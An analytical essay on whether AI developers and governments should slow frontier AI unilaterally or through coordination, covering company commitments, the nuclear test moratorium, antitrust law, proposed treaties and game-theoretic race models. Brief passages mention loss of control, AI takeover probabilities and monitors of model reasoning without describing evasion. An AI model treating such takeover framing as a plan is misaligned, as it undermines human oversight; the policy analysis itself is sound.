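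An actor may also want to follow the rule it would like everyone in its position to follow. If every leading company stopped whenever it could not show that its next system was safe, nobody would be left to race against. This reason depends on what would happen if everyone complied, not on the actual consequences of one company's choice. But it doesn't clearly favour stopping alone, because developers could instead all follow the rule "stop as soon as the others will stop too". If they could see what the others were doing, they could all stop without any of them falling behind.

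Other reasons do depend on what dropping out achieves. Dropping out might ease the pressure on rivals, who would have one fewer competitor to fear. The benefit is modest among half a dozen companies, since most of the pressure would remain. It could be large between the United States and China, but the country that dropped out would also give up far more than a company would.

Dropping out might also warn others of the danger, and a warning is more believable from a company that gives up money to make it. Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's pauses backed that warning at some financial cost. But rivals can always treat a warning as evidence about the company that gives it. When OpenAI announced its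 first pause, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After the September pause, President Trump said that the United States would not slow down because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. A longer pause might have had more influence, but a warning can also come too early. Sharpe repeats researcher Carl Shulman's warning that if a pause achieves little, people will be less willing to listen to the next call for one.

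Finally, a company that drops out of the race could put its people and computers to work on safety research and give the results away. Anthropic said that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week in July. If that share is typical, switching all of it to safety would multiply the amount by more than sixteen. But a company whose models are falling behind loses customers and investors, which makes the research hard to fund, and it may have to study other developers' models with whatever access they allow. This argument for dropping out is therefore stronger for a developer backed by an endowment or a government than for one that depends on sales.

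### Spending the lead too early

Shulman also makes the main objection to a slowdown by a leading country. In a May 2025 comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, he argued that the closer the international race is when the most powerful systems arrive, the less slack anyone has for making them safe. The United States had a meaningful lead. If it slowed down early without a lasting agreement, it would use up that lead before it mattered most and enter the dangerous stage about level with China. At that point, its government would need to be much more convinced of the danger to hold its companies back. Shulman supports international agreements and wants governments to be able to stop their own companies, but he compares a lone American pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China keep theirs.

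A commenter, Larks, replied that a pause by one country need not tighten the race. The other country might get so far ahead that it had more slack than anyone had before. It might see less need to hurry, and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Larks suggested imagining that China credibly paused alone, and asking how many of the benefits of that pause would also follow from an American one.

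Shulman thought China was less likely to pull far ahead or to pause too. He saw some truth in the point about copying, but still expected the gap to close. Suppose America is eight months ahead and pauses for six. Its lead shrinks to two months if China continues at full speed, or to five if China manages only half speed without a leader to copy. America therefore loses less of its lead if China depends on copying, but it still loses some. Elmore gives copying more weight and thinks a lone American pause would make the world safer by slowing development everywhere.

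The exchange suggests that the worst unilateral slowdown may be one that lasts just long enough for a rival to catch up, because the country then resumes in exactly the close race that Shulman fears. If the country stays out, its rival has room to be careful but also gains whatever power the technology brings. That might satisfy someone who worries only about loss of control and trusts the rival to be careful, but not someone who also worries about what China would do with AI that worked as intended. The objection has less force against a slowdown by a single American company, because its domestic rivals would keep most of the national lead.

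Shulman objects to slowing down early, and thinks a pause does more good the closer it comes to AGI. Sharpe counters that by then the industry would have more momentum and a defector would be closer to AGI. The argument for waiting also gets weaker as models improve. If Pachocki is right that no lab can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, the moment Shulman wanted to save the lead for may be near, and his reasoning starts to favour using that lead to slow down.

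### Promises that depend on rivals

An actor can reduce the risk of going first by making a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down if a rival does too. If the rival keeps racing, the actor has lost little. Such promises can turn unilateral restraint into coordinated restraint without a treaty. But if two companies each promise to slow down once the other does, both could keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. They need a shared starting date or somebody willing to move first, and each must be able to tell whether the other has slowed down.

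The last requirement is a serious problem for the commitments in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which cover three scenarios:

| Scenario | What triggers it | What Anthropic promises | Why it is hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Rivals may have strong models that they haven't released |
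| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can | It would have to know about the security and internal monitoring of every such developer, including Chinese ones |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to do as well, though not necessarily to delay | Competitors may keep the details and the cost secret |

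Anthropic's promise about being in the lead commits it to use up that lead by slowing down. Its promise about competitors' safety measures is closer to an offer of coordinated restraint, but a single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic could keep its promise to match a better safeguard without slowing down. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will then have to use its judgement.

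It may also be hard to tell whether Anthropic's own models are "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automated research. Anthropic takes the second condition to mean progress at roughly twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. In July it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that figure can't be compared directly with the threshold because it uses a later baseline and a narrower set of tasks. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to pin down.

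The scenarios also don't cover the situation in which people most fear a race. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, none of the commitments requires Anthropic to delay.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise, which applies when OpenAI is behind, would work well with Anthropic's promise to slow down when it is ahead, because a leader has more time to spend on safety if its closest pursuer has joined it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor deserved its help, and the Charter also commits it to being at the cutting edge.

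It is doubtful whether OpenAI would still act on this clause. Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists it as surviving the company's restructuring along with the rest of the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, does not repeat the clause. Altman says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI has not plainly withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

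OpenAI now wants every frontier lab to commit to giving up superintelligence rather than human control. It also says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Anthropic has the same difficulty in applying Appendix A. Each company could therefore make its promises more useful to the other by disclosing more about its own models and safeguards.

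### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear powers tried both informal restraint and a conditional promise between 1958 and 1963. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. Meanwhile, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began, if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. After a few last Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped, without a treaty or inspectors.

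The moratorium lasted almost three years, surviving France's first nuclear test and the Soviet shooting down of an American spy plane. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb a day or so later. Over the following two months it set off dozens more, including the most powerful in history. It had evidently prepared for these tests while the talks continued. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that his country should never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

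In June 1963 Kennedy nevertheless promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The promise was safer than the earlier moratorium because other countries could detect atmospheric tests without inspectors on Soviet soil. In the same speech, he announced new talks in Moscow. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

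Kennedy's approach resembled one that the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Osgood wanted a state to begin with small unilateral steps, announce each in advance, carry it out on schedule and invite its rival to respond in kind. Under his plan, the state would persist for a while without a response, take larger steps if the rival reciprocated, and always keep its ability to retaliate. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that events in 1963 largely supported the theory. But Kennedy's offer was not solely responsible for what followed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the previous autumn, the West had already proposed a similar partial ban, and the parties had agreed to hold the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke.

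An AI developer that followed Osgood would start with a step smaller than a halt, such as giving outside evaluators more access or delaying one large training run for a fixed time. It would do more if its rivals reciprocated. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's promise on independent evaluators is a small example of the response Osgood hoped for.

Larger steps would be riskier in AI than they were in 1963. Kennedy kept the American nuclear arsenal, and Shulman points out that deterrence needs only a fairly small one, so a nuclear power can safely make a gesture even if its rival ignores it. A developer or country that gives up its lead in AI has no comparable protection. A rival that broke an AI moratorium might also use the time to automate its research and pull further ahead, whereas the Soviet tests of 1961 did not remove America's ability to retaliate. As Sharpe notes, restrictions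 on AI would probably be far harder to verify than limits on atmospheric tests, and many of the successful agreements date from roughly 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually favourable period for cooperation.

The number of competitors matters too. France and China refused to sign the test ban, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964, but neither could quickly match the American or Soviet arsenal. An AI company that refused to slow down, however, might already be at the frontier.

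The treaty also did not stop the development of nuclear weapons. Both superpowers kept testing underground for decades and built many more bombs. The nearest equivalent in AI might be an agreement that barred companies from releasing certain models but let them train those models and use them internally. Rivals might find that easy to accept, but it would do little about the danger that most worries those who want to slow down.

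## The case for organising restraint among rivals

A developer that slows down alone leaves the risk of catastrophe from its rivals in place and loses ground to them. The case for coordinated restraint is that it can address both problems. A slowdown that covers every frontier developer reduces the risk from all of them, and no participant falls behind another by taking part.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18%. If one company stops, the risk falls only to about 15%. If all five slow down enough to halve their own risk, it falls to just under 10%, and their order in the race stays the same. If only four slow down, the risk is still only about 11%, but the fifth company gains on the others every month. The numbers are invented, but they show why supporters of a joint slowdown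 care so much about which companies it covers.

According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals.

### Agreements between companies

The simplest arrangement would involve only the handful of companies at the frontier. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

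1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with any similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
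5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

This scheme starts a pause each time a test reveals a danger, whereas a general moratorium starts on a chosen date. Developers would also hold back related research and restrict access to similar models already in service. They can't restrict a model whose weights anybody can download, so participants would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models. That would be a large concession for Chinese developers, who published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

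Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing a test and which models count as similar. The amount of coordination depends on how "similar" is defined. If it means nearly identical, rivals can continue almost all their work. If it means any model of comparable strength, one company's failed test stops the whole industry, and companies have a reason to dispute every result.

The scheme comes in four versions. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily in response to public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which tests their models and alerts every client when a model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses.

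The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 resembled the situation the scheme was designed for. Everybody in the industry soon knew about it, and OpenAI paused some of its training, but Anthropic pointed to its own guardrails and carried on. The loosest version of the scheme therefore failed at the third step. An agreement made beforehand might have done better, because Anthropic would have had to show that its models were different instead of just saying so.

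On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed an agreement under which developers would not cross "common limits" on capability until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

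To measure capability, Pachocki suggests log-perplexity alongside other tests. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new and unknown capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, equivalent to about two tokens, but does not propose that range as the limit.

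Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the measure a good candidate and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors. It would still be awkward to write into an agreement. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with logarithms adding up to 100. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 150, they score 1.0 and 0.67, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but it would not address Exame's point that training after the initial phase can make a model more capable without changing its score for that phase.

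OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed people, and to raise that limit as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

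A scheme that companies run themselves also lets them set their own speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should have that power, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. Even someone who trusts the companies' motives should worry that any participant can leave the scheme when it becomes expensive.

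### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes agreements between companies harder still. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a pact between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. A prosecutor or a disappointed customer could describe an agreement to delay new models as such a pact.

A safety motive might not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

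Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, and courts are more lenient towards technical standards than towards limits on output. A company can also decide on its own to slow down. The legal danger comes from promising a competitor that it will, which gives companies one reason to appeal to the US government instead of to each other.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party such as a shared auditor could avoid some of the difficulty, because developers would not have to deal with each other directly. Some legal risk would remain, since courts can still find a conspiracy among competitors who coordinate through a go-between.

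In September 2026 Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Both can be right, because sharing safety research carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a maximum speed of development. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed any antitrust exemption and said a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind one.

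The companies have since agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, under a White House accord signed on 29 September. But because the accord is voluntary, it can't suspend antitrust law. Congress could pass an exemption. The Justice Department could state that it did not intend to challenge a particular plan, although private parties could still sue. The Defense Production Act has provided a third route, giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under government supervision. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

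The problem is greater for OpenAI's latest proposal than for Amodei's. OpenAI's common limits would be an agreement between competitors not to make a product above a certain quality, which is legally risky without government backing. Amodei wants Congress to set the limits, and companies would not be conspiring by obeying a statute.

### Rules within one country

A law can also bind companies that would never volunteer. In June Amodei asked Congress to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment.

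Amodei's November proposal would address part of this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and that regulators could block either step or a commercial release. The proposed law would also place independent evaluators inside the companies. thezvi reports, with approval, that Amodei wants individual states to be able to set stricter rules, and wants companies that comply to remain open to lawsuits over harm they cause.

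The most direct limit on speed is a waiting period. Companies increasingly use each model to help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give researchers time to study the model before it influenced its successors. METR has estimated that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker. If that is roughly right, a waiting period would act on the main cause of that acceleration.

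Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exception for safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this wait hopelessly inadequate and optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because the previous model keeps working in the meantime. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months.

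An American statute would not slow Chinese developers, who are usually six to twelve months behind. Amodei, quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead without letting Chinese projects overtake them. A domestic rule can therefore keep cautious American companies from losing ground to American rivals, but a slowdown longer than that lead would put the country at a disadvantage to China.

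### Agreements between states

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes organising restraint in three steps. First, companies let evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei says the steps need not follow strictly in that order.

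The third step has levels of its own, which the Los Angeles Times lists from the easiest to the hardest.

| What governments would agree | What it would slow |
|---|---|
| To ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Those uses only |
| To test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | The release of models that do badly |
| To set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | AI's contribution to building stronger AI |
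| To pace all development, or pause it | The frontier as a whole |

The agreements that would do more to slow frontier AI development are also harder to reach. Optimists and pessimists about cooperation therefore need not disagree, since the optimists may have in mind the agreements at the top of the table and the pessimists those at the bottom. The first two levels would still be worth having, partly because governments could practise working together while giving up little, but they would barely slow the race.

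Amodei places most hope in the speed limit, arguing that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress gives up little strategic advantage. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a missile cap fixes a quantity, so both sides know where they will stand in ten years. Under a speed limit, capabilities keep growing and the country in front stays in front. That suits the United States better than China, which would be promising to catch up more slowly.

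In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline might stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it wouldn't slow AI development.

### What the companies said and did in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a global mechanism to pause development, according to Axios. It asked for the ability to pause, not for a pause, a distinction ControlAI's staff made in the title of their reply. The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed in July, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The AI Daily Brief reported that critics suspected the industry of wanting rules that would suit it, and asked why it needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

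Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of 12 September. According to Berkowitz, the heads of the main rival laboratories replied within nine hours. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need for pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

They did not all endorse the same thing. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would delay products without slowing frontier research. Altman said that progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could be, because safety measures take time and money.

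After rejecting a slowdown, President Trump invited the companies to the White House and on 29 September signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord commits the companies to better oversight but lets them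 choose how fast to go. At the same event, Trump said the contest over superintelligence would have one winner and probably no second place.

The companies' own conduct since the essay has been mixed.

| Company | Steps towards caution | Main releases since 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admitted outside evaluators; delayed its next training run; adopted a 14-day wait; paused general release of new frontier models | Claude Opus 5.5 in September; Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November |
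| OpenAI | Promised similar access to evaluators; suspended training of its newest models and dropped a release in September; published its perplexity figures | GPT-6 Sol in September; GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Google | Signed the White House accord | Four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |

Anthropic has gone furthest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), it delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. Mathur reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

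Some of this has more than one explanation. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of over a month in its share prospectus, and said the purpose was to protect its model from theft. Sceptics online suggested that the company had missed its schedule and was taking credit for restraint. Outsiders can't tell from the length of a delay whether it was voluntary. Moving staff away from capabilities work is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because a company that was merely late would want to keep them there.

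The releases don't contradict what the companies promised. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic. A new product also doesn't show that the frontier has moved, since companies often finish models months before releasing them. But Google's releases show no sign of slowing, though a reader of the September statements might have expected them to slow.

Most of these steps were also unilateral. The delays, the suspended training and the waiting period were each one company's decision, and the other companies did not match them.

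On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. Alaga and Schuett wanted a coordinated pause to include withholding research that others could use to build something dangerous. The statement shows that the two fiercest competitors can jointly hold something back when the danger is specific and a government is involved. The companies did not announce a pause in cryptographic research or in developing the models that had made the discoveries.

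### Stopping instead of pacing

Some people think pacing accepts far too much risk. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour doesn't help a driver who has no idea where the edge is, so the driver should stop. Pacing makes sense only if developers will recognise a dangerous level of capability before they reach it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Advocates of a halt doubt that anyone will know when enough work has been done.

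In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill's definitions would make some existing AI illegal. The bill has not become law. If it did, the United States would be restraining itself unilaterally unless other countries passed similar laws.

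MIRI's draft treaty is meant to avoid that difficulty by starting with the United States and China together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text. The treaty would limit the scale of training and prohibit some research to delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Current applications would stay in use, but people would forgo whatever benefits more advanced systems would have brought while the agreement lasted, possibly for decades.

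Pacing and stopping are more similar than their supporters' disagreement suggests. Under Pachocki's common limits, developers would wait at the first limit until they had reached a milestone in monitoring. That wait would be brief if they reached the milestone in three months, but it would amount to a permanent ban on more capable systems if nobody ever did. People who disagree about whether to pace or to stop may mainly disagree about how hard the safety problem is. They could sign the same agreement, provided that it required developers to reach the milestone before passing the limit, however long that took.

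### Whether politics allows it

The most common objection to coordinated restraint is that it won't happen. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The American president wants to win, and Beijing has denounced the proposal. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a slowdown would hurt people outside the industry. Amodei also thinks a full pause is unlikely soon, because governments would struggle to verify it and some might cheat, according to *Шефът на "Антропик"* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

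Supporters can answer that what is politically possible has been changing quickly. At the start of 2026 no frontier company had called for a pause mechanism, but by mid-September the heads of four had endorsed slower progress. Trump signed an accord on outside audits in the same month that he dismissed pacing, and according to its text, its measures might eventually become law. Most of this change, though, has been on measures that require little sacrifice. Governments and companies have become more willing to inspect AI development, but there is much less evidence that they are willing to delay it.

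A second answer is that agreements take years to prepare and opportunities to adopt them can be short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that nobody will adopt its treaty immediately, and sets out stages leading up to it. If an accident changed governments' minds, they would need to have a text and a way to check compliance ready. An accident could also have the opposite effect. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

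In a post that Berkowitz quotes, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. This confuses unilateral restraint with coordinated restraint, since a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still decline to follow it alone. But the challenge has some merit, because four companies said on the same day that they wanted to go slower, and each could have offered to delay a particular training run if the government arranged for the others to do the same. Such an offer would require nothing of a company unless its rivals accepted, and it would be much harder to dismiss than an essay.

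Casar has called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next session of Congress. The ban would be narrower than his bill with Sanders. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he considers dangerous for any company to attempt. Casar, who campaigns for a halt, and Amodei, who heads a leading developer, therefore both want legislation on the same activity, though a ban would leave much less of it legal than a waiting period would.

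## When racing is the best reply to a rival

Rivals might fail to organise restraint even if they all fear a catastrophe. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he expected any arms-control agreement around superintelligence to be extremely unstable, because the incentive to break out of it, and the fear that others would, are too strong. The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

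That describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Carlsmith suspects that the race is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Which is right depends on how dangerous racing is, how much restraint helps, and how bad it would be to lose.

### A worked example

Carlsmith imagines a race between your country and a rival. If only your country rushes ahead, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If only the rival does, it is 60%, because you expect to be more careful. If neither does, it is 10%.

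The best replies also depend on how much you value each outcome. Let extinction be worth 0, a world order led by your country 1, and one led by your rival v, which lies between 0 and 1. A shared order is worth (1 + v)/2, halfway between the last two. If both countries rush, assume that the risk is 55% and that each is equally likely to win. Your rival sees the situation as you do, with the roles reversed. The first three risks come from Carlsmith's illustration, and we added the other assumptions to complete the example. None of them is a forecast.

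Your expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You restrain** | 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 = 0.45(1 + v) | 0.4v |
| **You race** | 0.5 | 0.45 × (1 + v)/2 = 0.225(1 + v) |

If your rival restrains, you get 0.45(1 + v) by restraining too and 0.5 by racing, so restraint is at least as good when v is at least 0.11. If your rival races, you get 0.225(1 + v) by racing and 0.4v by restraining, so racing is better for every v up to 1. The game is therefore a stag hunt when v is above 0.11 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below. With these risks, you would want to race against a restrained rival only if you thought a world led by that rival was barely better than extinction.

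Restraint can still be the worse choice, because your rival may not stop. Suppose v is 0.3 and you think your rival will hold back with probability p. Restraint gives you 0.585p + 0.12(1 − p), and racing gives you 0.5p + 0.2925(1 − p). Restraint is better only if p is at least 67%. A country that is 60% sure its rival will hold back should therefore race, even though it would much prefer that both stopped.

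The confidence you need falls quickly as losing becomes less terrible:

| Value of a rival-led order (v) | Type of game | How sure you must be that the rival will restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount of confidence is enough |
| 0.3 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 0.44 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 0.8 | Stag hunt | 22% |

If you don't know what your rival will do and treat racing and restraint as equally likely, restraint is the better choice once v exceeds 0.44.

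Racing may not be the best reply to a rival who races, since a second reckless project can add to the danger from the first. At v = 0.8, holding back while your rival races is worth 0.32. Joining the race is worth 0.9 times the chance of survival, so holding back is better if the risk of a joint race exceeds about 64%. If each project could cause extinction and their failures were completely independent, the risk would be 80%, and holding back would be your best choice whatever your rival does. At v = 0.3, the threshold is about 82%, so racing would still be better.

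The example also relies heavily on each side's belief that its own project is safer. Each country thinks its own project has a 50% chance of ending in extinction and the other's has a 60% chance, and they can't both be right. If each put its own risk at 55%, being the only one to race would be worth 0.45 instead of 0.5, and restraint would be the best reply to restraint for any v above zero.

### What the prisoner's dilemma gets right

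Carlsmith's risks are very high, and many people who worry about AI would put them lower. Suppose that joint restraint always cuts the risk to a fifth of what it would be if you raced alone, as it does in Carlsmith's figures. The lower the risk, the less you can mind losing before the temptation to race returns:

| Risk if you race alone | Risk if both restrain | Lowest v at which you should answer restraint with restraint |
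|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 40% | 8% | 0.30 |
| 25% | 5% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.84 |

If the risk of extinction is 10%, someone who thinks a world led by the rival would be half as good as one led by their own side is in a prisoner's dilemma. They might be sincerely alarmed by that risk and want an agreement, but still be tempted to break it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a similar model. It assigns zero to a world where nobody builds superintelligence, a gain W to winning the race and a loss D to extinction. If the other side holds back, racing leads to a win with probability 1 − q and to extinction with probability q. Once q exceeds W/(W + D), holding back is the better reply, and the race becomes a stag hunt. That threshold is 10% if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

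The post treats a ratio of nine to one as conservative and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more. It infers that, by the laboratory leaders' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. This inference depends mostly on the ratio, though. In the worked example, a ratio of nine corresponds to a shared order worth 0.9, meaning that leading the world is only slightly better than sharing it. That is plausible for an ordinary citizen, but less obviously true of a government that sees its rival as a tyranny, or of a company founder who has spent a career trying to win. A commenter on the post adds that ageing leaders might see fast progress as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely, which would make winning soon worth a great deal to them.

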